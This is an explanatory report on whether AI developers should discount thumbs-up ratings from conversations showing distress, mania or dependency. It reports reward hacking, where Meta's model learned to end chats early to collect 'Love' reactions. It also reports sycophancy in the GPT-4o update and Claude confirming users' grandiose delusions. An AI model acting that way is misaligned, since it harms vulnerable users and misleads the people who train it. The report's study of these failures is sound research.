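# Discounting user feedback from conversations that show distress, mania or dependency

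## How user ratings train an assistant, and the proposal to discount some of them

Most AI assistants let users rate replies, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Some companies train later versions of the assistant on these ratings, so that the kinds of replies users liked become more common. Under a proposed correction called discounting, a company would run a detector over the rated conversations and flag those in which the user appears distressed, manic, delusional or dependent on the assistant. Ratings from flagged conversations would then count for less in training, or not at all.

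Mania is a state of abnormally raised mood and energy, often with grandiose ideas and little need for sleep. Dependency here means reliance on or attachment to the assistant that displaces a person's own judgment, relationships or obligations. People in these states may approve of replies that harm them. For example, someone in a manic episode who believes they have overturned modern physics may give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees, and that rating looks the same in the company's data as a thumbs-up for a good recipe.

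### From a thumbs-up to a changed assistant

A language model first learns from a large body of text. Developers then adjust its behavior in a stage called post-training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, outlines how the company does this. OpenAI fine-tunes the model on examples of good replies and then applies reinforcement learning. The model produces replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behavior.

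User ratings affect training through the scores given to the model's replies. People can't rate every reply the model produces during training, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate each one. It learns from reward data, the ratings and comparisons people have already made.

The calculation depends on the form of the data. When a person has compared two replies to the same prompt, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

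P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score. If A and B have equal scores, the odds are even, and if A scores one point higher, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. A thumbs-up applies to a single reply, so there is no pair to compare. Developers instead train the reward model to estimate the probability p that a reply will receive a thumbs-up, with a penalty of −log p when the user gave one and −log(1 − p) when the user did not.

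A rating therefore shifts the score of every reply with features similar to the one rated. One manic user's thumbs-up has a negligible effect, but thousands of ratings that lean the same way can change how the trained assistant talks to everybody, including people who have never rated anything.

### Paid annotators and ordinary users

Reward data has traditionally come from paid annotators, who follow written guidelines and choose between replies the developer gives them. Ordinary users usually don't rate replies, and when they do, they are rating replies to their own messages, for whatever reason they like. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a report from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators' judgments may not reflect the priorities of the people who use the product. The newsletter Interconnects, by contrast, traces sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree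 with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, to arrangements in which the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. A person who writes a grand theory has a stake in it that an annotator reading it does not.

Single ratings are also harder to learn from than comparisons, because a rating at the end of a long conversation may reflect the last reply, an earlier one or the user's own messages. To measure part of this difficulty, Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, discarded one reply from each pair, and trained a reward model on the rest. Its accuracy at picking the preferred reply fell by only about 3%. The experiment tested only the effect of losing the pairs, not what changes when the raters are users with something at stake.

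Han and colleagues did their main work on live data from the Meta AI chatbot, whose users can press and hold on a reply to give it a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. They built a training set of one million examples in which they raised the share of loved messages to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict the reaction from the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. They then trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in how much weight they gave this reward relative to fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety, and gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

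| Version | Weight on Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | none | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The training led users to give more hearts. But users tend to leave a heart as they say goodbye, so the aggressive version began to end conversations that had barely started, and both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Developers call this reward hacking, where a model learns to overuse a surface feature that goes with high scores.

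Love reactions clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. In one example, a user says they are unhappy, and both replies ask whether they would like to talk about it. The baseline reply ends by asking what is on their mind, while the reply that the reward model scored higher ends with encouragement and a list of resources. The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Because loved messages were about a hundred times as common in the training set as in natural use, a small, emotionally engaged group of raters had a great deal of influence on training. Han and colleagues did not report how many of these raters were in crisis.

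A later Meta report, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), is more cautious about such signals. It describes how Meta trained chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with annotators' preferences as the main reward. The researchers judged models of user signals "unsuitable for direct optimization" in reinforcement learning. Users gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, which taught the reward model to favor verbosity over questions. They also gave it at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The reward models also relied too heavily on the sentiment of earlier turns, so they scored the mood of the conversation instead of the quality of the last reply. Meta still used a thumbs-up predictor to help rank candidate replies when engineers selected examples for fine-tuning.

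### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving user ratings happened at OpenAI. On Thursday, April 24, 2025, the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. It finished the rollout the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

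In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". On May 2, it explained that the update had combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favors agreeable replies. Besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

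OpenAI's pre-launch checks had not stopped the update. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and sided with the users. User approval therefore did harm both as a training signal and as evidence that the training had gone well. OpenAI has since said it will treat model behavior problems as grounds to block a launch and add sycophancy tests to its process.

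OpenAI's accounts leave it unclear whether training on thumbs data was new. In April OpenAI said it uses thumbs data to teach its models in general, but in May it presented the thumbs signal as an addition. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that a company with years of such data had apparently not used it this way before. OpenAI also did not say what its primary reward signal consists of, or how much of the damage came from the thumbs data rather than the other changes.

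The episode supports the discounting proposal less than it may seem to. It suggests that ratings pooled from all users can make a model more likely to agree with users. OpenAI published no breakdown of the ratings by users' mental state, so ratings from people in crisis may have had a large effect or almost none. If healthy users also reward agreement, filtering out ratings from flagged conversations would have left most of the pressure toward agreement in place.

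The promise to weight long-term satisfaction does not solve the problem of dependency either, because a dependent user may be satisfied for months. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. By that measure, someone who returns every day because they cannot stay away would also appear to find it useful.

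### What the proposal would change

Discounting needs a detector, which reads each rated conversation and decides whether to flag it, and a rule for the ratings in flagged conversations. The rule comes in three variants:

- Exclusion removes the rating from reward data, which amounts to a weight of zero.
- Down-weighting keeps the rating but multiplies its influence on the reward model by a fraction.
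- Holding for review keeps the rating out of training until a person, perhaps one with clinical training, has read the conversation and decided what to do with it.

Every version of the proposal discounts ratings by conversation and leaves the person's other ratings alone. If the same user rates a spreadsheet formula the following week, that rating counts in full. The user sees no difference in the conversation. A company would have to decide whether to discount thumbs-down ratings as well, since a distressed user who rejects a reply may be reporting a real failure.

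Excluding ratings from conversations that show distress, mania or dependency stops them from reinforcing bad replies, but it doesn't teach the assistant to give better ones. A reward model trained without ratings from manic conversations will still score replies in them, using patterns learned from other conversations. For example, an assistant that has learned to agree with users about their essays may also agree with a manic user's delusions.

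Selecting among ratings is already routine. Nie and colleagues cap each character's share of the conversations they sample at 3%. *WildReward* (2026), a method that extracts satisfaction ratings from ordinary chat logs, treats negative feedback in safety-related conversations as noise, because users often object when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. Both rules are based on the type of conversation and don't take the user's state into account.

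A proposal from Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, comes closer because it concerns the rater. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for this kind of training. They argue that annotators often answer without holding any real preference, and that developers should exclude or down-weight such answers. These can be identified by inconsistency, as when a person rates the same item differently on another day or when it is worded differently. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, which shows that the choice of raters can change what a model learns.

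Their test would miss many of the people whose ratings the proposal is meant to discount. A person with a fixed delusion may rate replies with perfect consistency. The thumbs-up accurately records a real preference, but a reply that satisfies it may not do the person any good. Mania might show up as inconsistency if a company could ask for the ratings again after the episode had passed, but chatbot users rarely rate the same reply twice.

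### Tahseen's argument about collusion

The published idea closest to the proposal comes from psychiatry. In *When AI Colludes* (2026), a viewpoint article in JMIR Mental Health, Hina Tahseen takes up the clinical term "collusion". A clinician colludes by accepting a patient's unreliable account without checking it against observation, information from other people or the known pattern of the illness. Psychiatrists treat this as an error even when the patient is honest. "The clinician's task is not to disbelieve, but to test the account", Tahseen writes. A patient who faces detention may play down psychotic symptoms, and one who wants a controlled drug may exaggerate distress.

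An AI system falls into something similar, on this argument, under three conditions:

1. The system takes input from a source whose reliability nobody has assessed.
2. Optimization rewards agreement with that input.
3. No mechanism exists to corroborate it.

Tahseen thinks the comparison is weak for the text models first learn from, which includes textbooks and research, but strong for preference data and live conversations, where the conditions are "routinely met".

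A thumbs-up fits the first two conditions well, because nobody assesses the rater and the reward model uses the rating to push the assistant toward similar responses. The condition about corroboration is harder to accept in full, because Meta balanced Love reactions against rewards for helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI had a primary signal that restrained sycophancy until the update weakened it. Tahseen acknowledges such safeguards but argues that none is based on a clinical account of when self-report becomes unreliable. A reward model can predict people's preferences very accurately without anyone asking whether those preferences are sound. Nothing that Meta or OpenAI has published contradicts this.

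Tahseen also acknowledges where the analogy fails. An AI system has no intent and no professional duty to a particular person, and it serves millions of unidentified users instead of one known patient. The last difference matters a good deal for a filter on ratings, because an automated detector has only the transcript, while a psychiatrist who doubts an account can ask another question or call a relative.

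Tahseen concludes from this that developers should assess the clinical reliability of self-report in preference data, separately from who is represented in the data. The second half of the article makes three proposals based on this conclusion, each with an output that others could check. Developers would work with clinical advisers and professional colleges on a labeling scheme for assistants that affect mental health. The scheme would specify when annotators should prefer a reply that challenges an apparently distorted account over one that affirms it, especially in cases of psychosis, mania and crisis. Developers would publish the scheme, report how far independent raters agree, and compare the model's behavior before and after training. They would also draw on the same clinical expertise for adversarial testing and audits of live conversations.

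Another proposal is for clinicians to ask patients about AI use as part of ordinary history-taking. The last is for regulators and the bodies that write frameworks for trustworthy AI, such as the World Health Organization, to add a criterion for systems that will operate in contexts relevant to mental health. The criterion would be that someone has examined the system's training and preference data for the biases known to undermine self-report.

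The labeling scheme works on annotators' comparisons. Tahseen does not ask companies to flag individual conversations and drop their thumbs-up, so none of this is quite the discounting of user ratings. The scheme would add a positive signal in favor of replies that gently disagree, which excluding ratings does not provide. Companies could use both methods together.

*When AI Colludes* is one psychiatrist's argument and reports no experiment. Tahseen acknowledges this and leaves open whether involving clinicians would make models safer. The article's main empirical support is an analysis of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, in which potentially disempowering conversations received more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Tahseen wrote in the preprint abstract that users prefer replies that distort reality, but softened this in the journal version to claim only that current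 feedback designs reinforce some potentially distorting interactions.

### What companies have disclosed

No laboratory appears to have said publicly that it filters or reweights ratings according to the user's mental state. This is weak evidence that none does, since laboratories disclose little about their reward data.

Meta has described the closest thing to this proposal. Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model penalized proper refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a reply that turns them down. They tried to remove the misleading examples with a lightweight safety classifier, but saw only marginal improvement. They ultimately applied no major filtering, partly to avoid introducing unexpected biases, and relied on the separate safety reward. Their attempt concerned unsafe requests, so it doesn't settle what would happen with mania or dependency, but it suggests that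 cleaner ratings do not automatically produce a better reward model. In the later Meta report, Nie and colleagues describe strict filtering of user conversations for privacy and safety, but do not mention the user's state. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that after the GPT-4o rollback it had "changed how we use feedback". That could mean a filter of this kind, a lower weight on all thumbs data, or something else.

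OpenAI has said much more about how ChatGPT should reply to people in distress, which is a separate matter. In the same August post, it announced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it was developing tools to detect signs of mental or emotional distress, so that ChatGPT can respond appropriately and point people to help. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes detailed guides to good and bad replies, which the company uses to train the model for conversations with users who show signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts or unhealthy attachment to the model. These measures change what the user reads, but a company could adopt all of them and still add the thumbs-up from the same conversation to its next batch of reward data, or drop the thumbs-up without improving the reply. Still, a company that can detect distress during a conversation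 already has much of what it would need to discount the rating afterward.

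## Whether ratings from distressed conversations mislead training

Even if a company can detect distress, mania or dependency in a conversation, discounting the user's ratings makes sense only if people in these states are more likely than other users to approve of replies that harm them.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which Tahseen cites, provides the largest body of evidence. It analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, and more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. The paper lists its first two authors under Anthropic, which holds the data.

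### What the researchers looked for

The study's subject was disempowerment, which overlaps with distress but is a different thing. A conversation disempowers someone, in the researchers' sense, if it leaves the person with less accurate beliefs, with value judgments that are not really their own, or with actions that go against their values. Transcripts rarely reveal what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. They graded three kinds:

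- Reality distortion potential is moderate when the assistant validates questionable beliefs, and severe when it confirms delusional ones or makes things up.
- Value judgment distortion potential is moderate when the user regularly asks the assistant what is right or wrong, and severe when the user hands over moral judgment altogether.
- Action distortion potential is moderate when the user delegates some significant decisions, and severe when the user delegates many decisions across different areas of life.

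A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding help. A larger model then graded the rest from none to severe, and over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's.

Severe cases were rare. In its summary of the work, Anthropic puts severe potential for reality distortion at about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value judgment distortion at 1 in 2,100 and for action distortion at 1 in 6,000. Some of these cases look much like mania or delusion. In one group of conversations, users claimed to be prophets, divine beings or chosen ones, and Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy". The users then made larger claims and came back for more confirmation.

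Sharma and colleagues separately graded four "amplifying factors", which they expected to make disempowerment more likely. Three of them resemble what a discounting filter would look for: emotional attachment to the assistant, reliance and dependency, and vulnerability, which covers mental health crises, major life disruptions and isolation. Severe vulnerability appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential was more common in conversations with more severe vulnerability or dependency.

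### How users rated these conversations

When a Claude user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic receives the full text of the conversation anonymously and keeps it for longer than unrated conversations, which it deletes after a limited period. Sharma and colleagues sampled 563,612 rated conversations, spread evenly across months except for a partial last one, and ran the same classifiers on them. Users had given a thumbs-up in 79.8% of cases, and the researchers compared the rate for each type of conversation with this baseline.

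| Type of conversation | Thumbs-up rate against baseline |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe reality distortion potential | Above |
| Moderate or severe value judgment distortion potential | Above |
| Moderate or severe action distortion potential | Above |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above |
| Signs that the user had taken on a value judgment and regretted it | Well below |
| Signs that the user had acted on the assistant's guidance and regretted it | Well below |

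The paper describes the direction of these differences in its text but shows their size only in a chart. Sharma and colleagues considered adjusting for topic, but found the same pattern in every topic and reported the pooled result.

They do not report a similar check by month, and timing could account for part of the pattern. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in July 2025 and mostly stayed near that level. Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations, most noticeably after May 2025, so conversations with such potential are more likely to come from months when users rated Claude more favorably overall. Even if users were indifferent to disempowerment, timing alone could raise the thumbs-up rate for these conversations as much as four percentage points above the pooled baseline. Timing can't explain the low ratings that went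 with regret, because it would have raised those ratings.

Sharma and colleagues offer a second, weaker sign that users like these conversations. In high-risk topics, disempowerment potential was higher in months when the topic made up a larger share of rated conversations. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and psychology, compared with −0.92 for software development. But any two quantities that drift steadily over fourteen months will correlate strongly. The researchers also point out that the same pattern could appear if users disliked disempowerment in every topic but disliked it less in some.

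### From these ratings to distressed users

The comparison sorts ratings by what happened in the conversation, not by the user's state. Sharma and colleagues did grade the rated conversations for vulnerability, and found that moderate vulnerability rose over the period to about 4% of them by November 2025. But they do not report what ratings vulnerable, attached or dependent users gave, and none of their categories isolates mania. Anthropic already has the labels and ratings it would need to fill most of this gap.

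Vulnerability and disempowerment potential only partly overlap. Of the 1.5 million ordinary conversations, 31,222 showed moderate or severe vulnerability, while at most 28,255 showed moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds. So at least 2,900 conversations with vulnerable users lacked that level of disempowerment potential, and the real number is probably far higher. A person in crisis may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that calmed them and directed them to a helpline. A filter based on the user's state would discard that rating along with a thumbs-up for a reply that confirmed a delusion, even though a developer would want the reward model to learn from the helpline rating.

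Users also rate a single reply, while the classifier grades the whole conversation up to that point. A user might receive thirty replies that confirm a conspiracy, then give a thumbs-up to the next reply, which helps format a letter.

A more basic difficulty is that high ratings for a type of conversation need not change how the assistant behaves in it. The score that a reward model gives to reply y in conversation x can be split into two parts:

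r(x, y) = a(x) + b(x, y)

Here a(x) depends only on the conversation so far, while b(x, y) also depends on the reply. Reinforcement learning pushes the assistant toward the replies that score best in a given conversation. Since a(x) is the same for every possible reply, it doesn't affect the outcome. If people who discuss their spiritual missions simply rate generously, a(x) is high and the assistant learns nothing bad from their ratings. The ratings do damage only through b, when a validating reply earns more approval than a challenging one would have from the same person at the same moment.

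Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on how users would have rated a different reply. Their result for reality distortion potential comes closest to measuring b, because that category depends mainly on what the assistant did, while the other two categories depend heavily on what the user asked for. For example, someone who asks for a complete breakup message and receives one will usually be pleased, regardless of how the message affects the relationship.

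Finally, people choose whether to rate. Anthropic expects its users to rate more often when a reply is notably good or bad, which would give both extremes too much weight in the sample. How this works for people in crisis is unknown. A person in a manic episode might rate every reply, or be too absorbed to rate any. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that as models improve, fewer users click to complain about basic failures, so personal conversations make up more of the remaining feedback. In that case, ratings from such conversations would take up a growing share of reward data even if users' rating habits stayed the same.

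### Ratings from users who regret what they did

The low ratings after regret complicate the case for discounting. Users in this group had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers' definition also includes regret about using the assistant at all, such as "I keep coming back to you even though I know I shouldn't". A dependent user who acknowledges the dependency therefore belongs to a group that rated Claude well below the baseline.

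Part of this result follows from the labels, so the comparison is not a clean test of how harm affects ratings. The classifier could mark a regretted action or value judgment only if the user had expressed regret, resentment or something similar, and people who have just expressed resentment tend not to click a thumbs-up. The high ratings from users who had adopted false beliefs have a similar weakness, because the classifier accepted statements such as "thanks for opening my eyes" as evidence of an adopted belief, and grateful users tend to give high ratings.

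The remaining thumbs-down ratings are still useful because they match what these users wrote and correctly show the developer that something went wrong. Excluding every rating from a distressed or dependent conversation would discard this information. But relying on these ratings too heavily would be a mistake, because a thumbs-down may be attached to the wrong reply. For example, a user who returns after sending a disastrous text message that Claude drafted may be rating Claude's apology. A reward model trained on that rating would score the apology lower without changing the score of the original draft.

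Such warnings are also rarer than misplaced approval. Among the 1.5 million ordinary conversations, 0.048% showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, compared with 0.018% for regretted actions and none for regretted value judgments. A low rating for the last group must therefore rest on few cases. Sharma and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, since many people who regret following Claude's advice never return to say so. Users can approve a response immediately but may not regret following it until days or years later. If a user gives a drafted message a thumbs-up and later regrets sending it, the data will contain only the thumbs-up unless they reopen the conversation.

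### Whether a reward model acquires the preference

If users favor disempowering replies, a reward model trained on their ratings might learn to favor them too. Sharma and colleagues ran a related test on one of Anthropic's reward models, which the company calls preference models. The model was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies.

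The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations that ended with a message inviting a disempowering reply, such as a request to confirm a suspicion or to make a decision. Some of the invented users were in crisis, isolated or otherwise vulnerable. The team kept the 360 conversations most likely to draw out such replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had another model judge which replies supported disempowerment. They then applied best-of-N sampling, which takes N of the replies and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Raising N simulates harder training against that reward model without training anything.

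Suppose that 30% of the replies to some message are disempowering, and N is 8. If a reward model's scores are unrelated to disempowerment, the top-scoring reply will be disempowering 30% of the time, whatever N is. If the model always scores disempowering replies lowest, the top reply will be disempowering only when all eight are, which has a probability of 0.3^8, or less than one in 10,000. If it always scores them highest, the probability is 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%. Sharma and colleagues ran both extremes for comparison, and found that the ordinary reward model behaved much like one whose scores are unrelated to disempowerment. Selecting more strongly for high-scoring replies did not much change the share of disempowering ones.

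Anthropic's standard reward model did not show the strong preference for disempowerment that raw user ratings would suggest, which counts against the strongest version of the worry. But it also did not protect users who invited disempowering replies, and a flat average can hide preferences that cancel out. In one published example, an overwhelmed user who has not eaten by one in the afternoon asks the assistant to "just decide for me". The reward model gave 0.838 to a reply that ordered the user to stop and eat immediately, and −0.139 to one that suggested the same thing but left the decision to the user.

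Many people would agree with the reward model's preference here. Telling a tired, hungry person to have lunch is hardly harmful, and the other three published examples are about as ordinary: a toddler's tantrum, a child's unfinished homework during a divorce, and a roommate who pays bills late. The test's "disempowering" category includes a lot of brisk practical advice as well as replies that confirm delusions. The judging model was also unreliable and sometimes classified replies differently despite no apparent difference between them.

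The main limitation for the discounting proposal is that the researchers did not run the same test on a reward model trained on the thumbs data. They showed that users approved of these conversations and that a reward model trained for broader aims was roughly neutral. Experiments with simulated users examine the missing step, from user ratings to a changed assistant. The neutral result fits OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, in which user feedback weakened another reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. How much harm misleading ratings can do probably depends on how much else goes into the reward.

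### People in general prefer to be told they are right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) compares two replies to the same kind of situation, a comparison missing from the Claude data. It reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 adults in the United States who were not selected for distress. The researchers decided which kind of reply each participant received.

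In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or agreed with the forum. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either affirmed their actions or did not.

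| Effect of the sycophantic reply | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply, on a 7-point scale | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the replies that distorted their judgment. Those who received these replies also trusted the model more, and in the live chat they were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, half of those in the sycophantic condition apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

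This is close to a direct measurement of b in the general population. Each participant saw only one kind of reply and judged it alone, much as a chatbot user does when clicking thumbs up or down. The preference for sycophantic replies held after Cheng and colleagues adjusted for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, and none of these traits significantly changed its strength. The researchers conclude that almost anyone may be susceptible, not just people who were already vulnerable. Asking users to rate honesty instead of satisfaction probably wouldn't help, because participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

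The experiments leave some doubt because they compared flattering replies only with replies that disapproved of what participants had done. They had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. People may prefer agreement to criticism and still be happy with a tactful correction. The experiments also used everyday disputes about who owes whom an apology. A person in a manic episode who asks whether they have been chosen to save the world has much more at stake, and the experiments don't show how that person would rate being told no.

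The findings are still a problem for a narrow filter, which helps only to the extent that distress makes people reward validation more than other users do. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues measured whether it does. If people in distress reward validation as much as everyone else, the reward model will learn the same preference from the remaining ratings, and the company will have lost data, including the warnings from users with regrets, without any benefit.

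### How a rater's state could enter the reward

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (September 2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that paid annotators who label data under sustained stress may begin to prefer different replies. The labels used in training would then reflect the annotator's condition as well as the quality of the reply. They distinguish this from sycophancy because a stressed annotator might reward a certain emotional tone whether or not the reply agrees with anyone's beliefs.

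Their formulation extends the Bradley–Terry model by letting the score depend on the rater's state, s:

P(A preferred to B, in state s) = σ(r(A, s) − r(B, s))

The reward model is not given the rater's state s, so it learns from the average of these probabilities over the raters' mix of states. If states vary randomly around a stable preference, their effects average out as the data grow. But if one state is persistently common and pushes choices in one direction, more data will not remove the bias.

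How much distressed raters distort training depends on their share of the comparisons. In a hypothetical example, calm raters score a gentle challenge one point above an affirming reply, while distressed raters score the affirming reply two points above the challenge. Calm raters then choose the affirming reply about 27% of the time, and distressed raters about 88%. If 5% of comparisons come from distressed raters, the affirming reply wins 30% of the time overall, and the reward model scores the challenge 0.85 points higher instead of 1, a small distortion. If half the comparisons come from distressed raters, the affirming reply wins 57% of the time, and the reward model scores it higher than the challenge. Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same proportions would not change these results.

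Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis. They offer definitions, five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but report no measurements of raters' states or of how those states affect labels. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and much less comes from ranking replies. They did not study chatbot users or test whether distress makes people favor validation.

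A rater's mental state may bias the reward model more when the rater is a user than when the rater is an annotator. An annotator's bad week has little to do with the conversation being labeled, so its effect is spread thinly across all topics. A user's state often shows in the conversation itself. Distressed users might be 5% of all raters but a majority of those rating conversations about secret surveillance or a cosmic mission. Because the reward model scores each reply in the context of its conversation, it could learn to favor affirmation only in conversations like these, and a developer who tested the assistant on ordinary questions would not notice. Excluding distressed users' ratings could remove the most bias in these conversations, but it would also leave the reward model with the fewest ratings to learn from there.

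## Detecting distress, mania and dependency, and the errors detectors make

To discount ratings from people in crisis, a company first has to decide what a crisis looks like in text. Distress, mania and dependency look very different. A suicidal user may write about wanting to die, a user in a manic episode may write that life has never been better, and a dependent user may only ask what to have for lunch. A detector built to find signs of suffering will probably identify the suicidal user but miss the other two.

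Manic users are the worst ones for a detector to miss, because someone elated that the assistant has confirmed what they believe is a great discovery has an obvious reason to give the assistant positive feedback.

### What each state looks like in a conversation

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes three taxonomies of sensitive conversations. The first covers psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, along with milder signals such as isolated delusions. The second covers suicide and self-harm. The third covers emotional reliance, which OpenAI distinguishes from healthy use by looking for "exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships", well-being or obligations.

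Sharma and colleagues instead use separate scales for vulnerability, attachment and reliance, and have published the full instructions they gave the classifier.

| State | OpenAI's category | Scale in Sharma and colleagues | What makes a case severe on that scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Suicide and self-harm | Vulnerability | Acute crisis, near-total isolation or any suicidal thoughts |
| Mania or delusion | Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | No scale for the user's state; reality distortion potential covers the assistant's part | The assistant confirms a delusional belief |
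| Emotional dependency | Emotional reliance | Attachment | The user's sense of self depends on the assistant |
| Practical dependency | Emotional reliance, where obligations suffer | Reliance and dependency | The user cannot function without the assistant |

The vulnerability scale depends mainly on how distressed the user sounds. Sharma and colleagues tell the classifier to weigh expressed distress above objective circumstances and to lower the grade for support from others and normal functioning. The scale does catch some people who feel fine. One of its examples of a severe case is a user who eats 800 calories a day and feels "amazing", because the instructions class every active eating disorder as severe. They have no such rule for mania. A user who barely sleeps, is spending their savings on a new company and feels wonderful might fit the scale's general definition, a compromised capacity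 for autonomy, but none of the examples would lead the classifier to that conclusion.

Delusions are graded under reality distortion potential, which depends on the assistant's behavior. If the assistant corrects a deluded user throughout, the grade is "none", however deluded the user is. This suits a study of disempowerment, but a ratings filter built on this scale would keep the thumbs-down a deluded user gives to a careful correction. That rating misleads the reward model as much as a thumbs-up for confirming the delusion.

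Delusions are also hard to identify from text alone. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites the standard psychiatric definition of delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". A transcript can show that a belief is fixed only if somebody challenges it, but in the logs studied, which came from people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, about 65% of the chatbot's messages affirmed or encouraged the user. The users also did not always sound unwell. One thanked the chatbot for being "the best mental lab partner a monkey could ask for".

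Sharma and colleagues give the classifier a useful test for practical dependency, which is to ask what happens when the AI is unavailable. Long conversations, daily use and personal disclosures do not count by themselves. But it is rarely possible to tell from a single transcript what happens without the AI. Their examples of moderate reliance include a user who came back three times in one day, and another who discussed a partner over 15 to 20 conversations in three months. The classifier was given one conversation at a time, so it could detect such patterns only when the user mentioned them.

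Even a correct label does not mean that a rating is unreliable. One example of moderate vulnerability is a parent whose eight-year-old has just been diagnosed with leukemia and who wants to know what to ask the doctors. The parent is plainly in distress, but can probably judge a list of questions for an oncologist as well as anyone.

### Flagging a message, a conversation or an account

A rating applies to one reply, but evidence about the user's state may appear anywhere in the conversation or in earlier ones. OpenAI's October 2025 prevalence estimates show how much the unit of analysis matters.

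| Possible signs | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The categories overlap. For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warns that all these estimates may change materially as its methods improve. At the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite for ChatGPT, 0.07% would be about 560,000 people a week.

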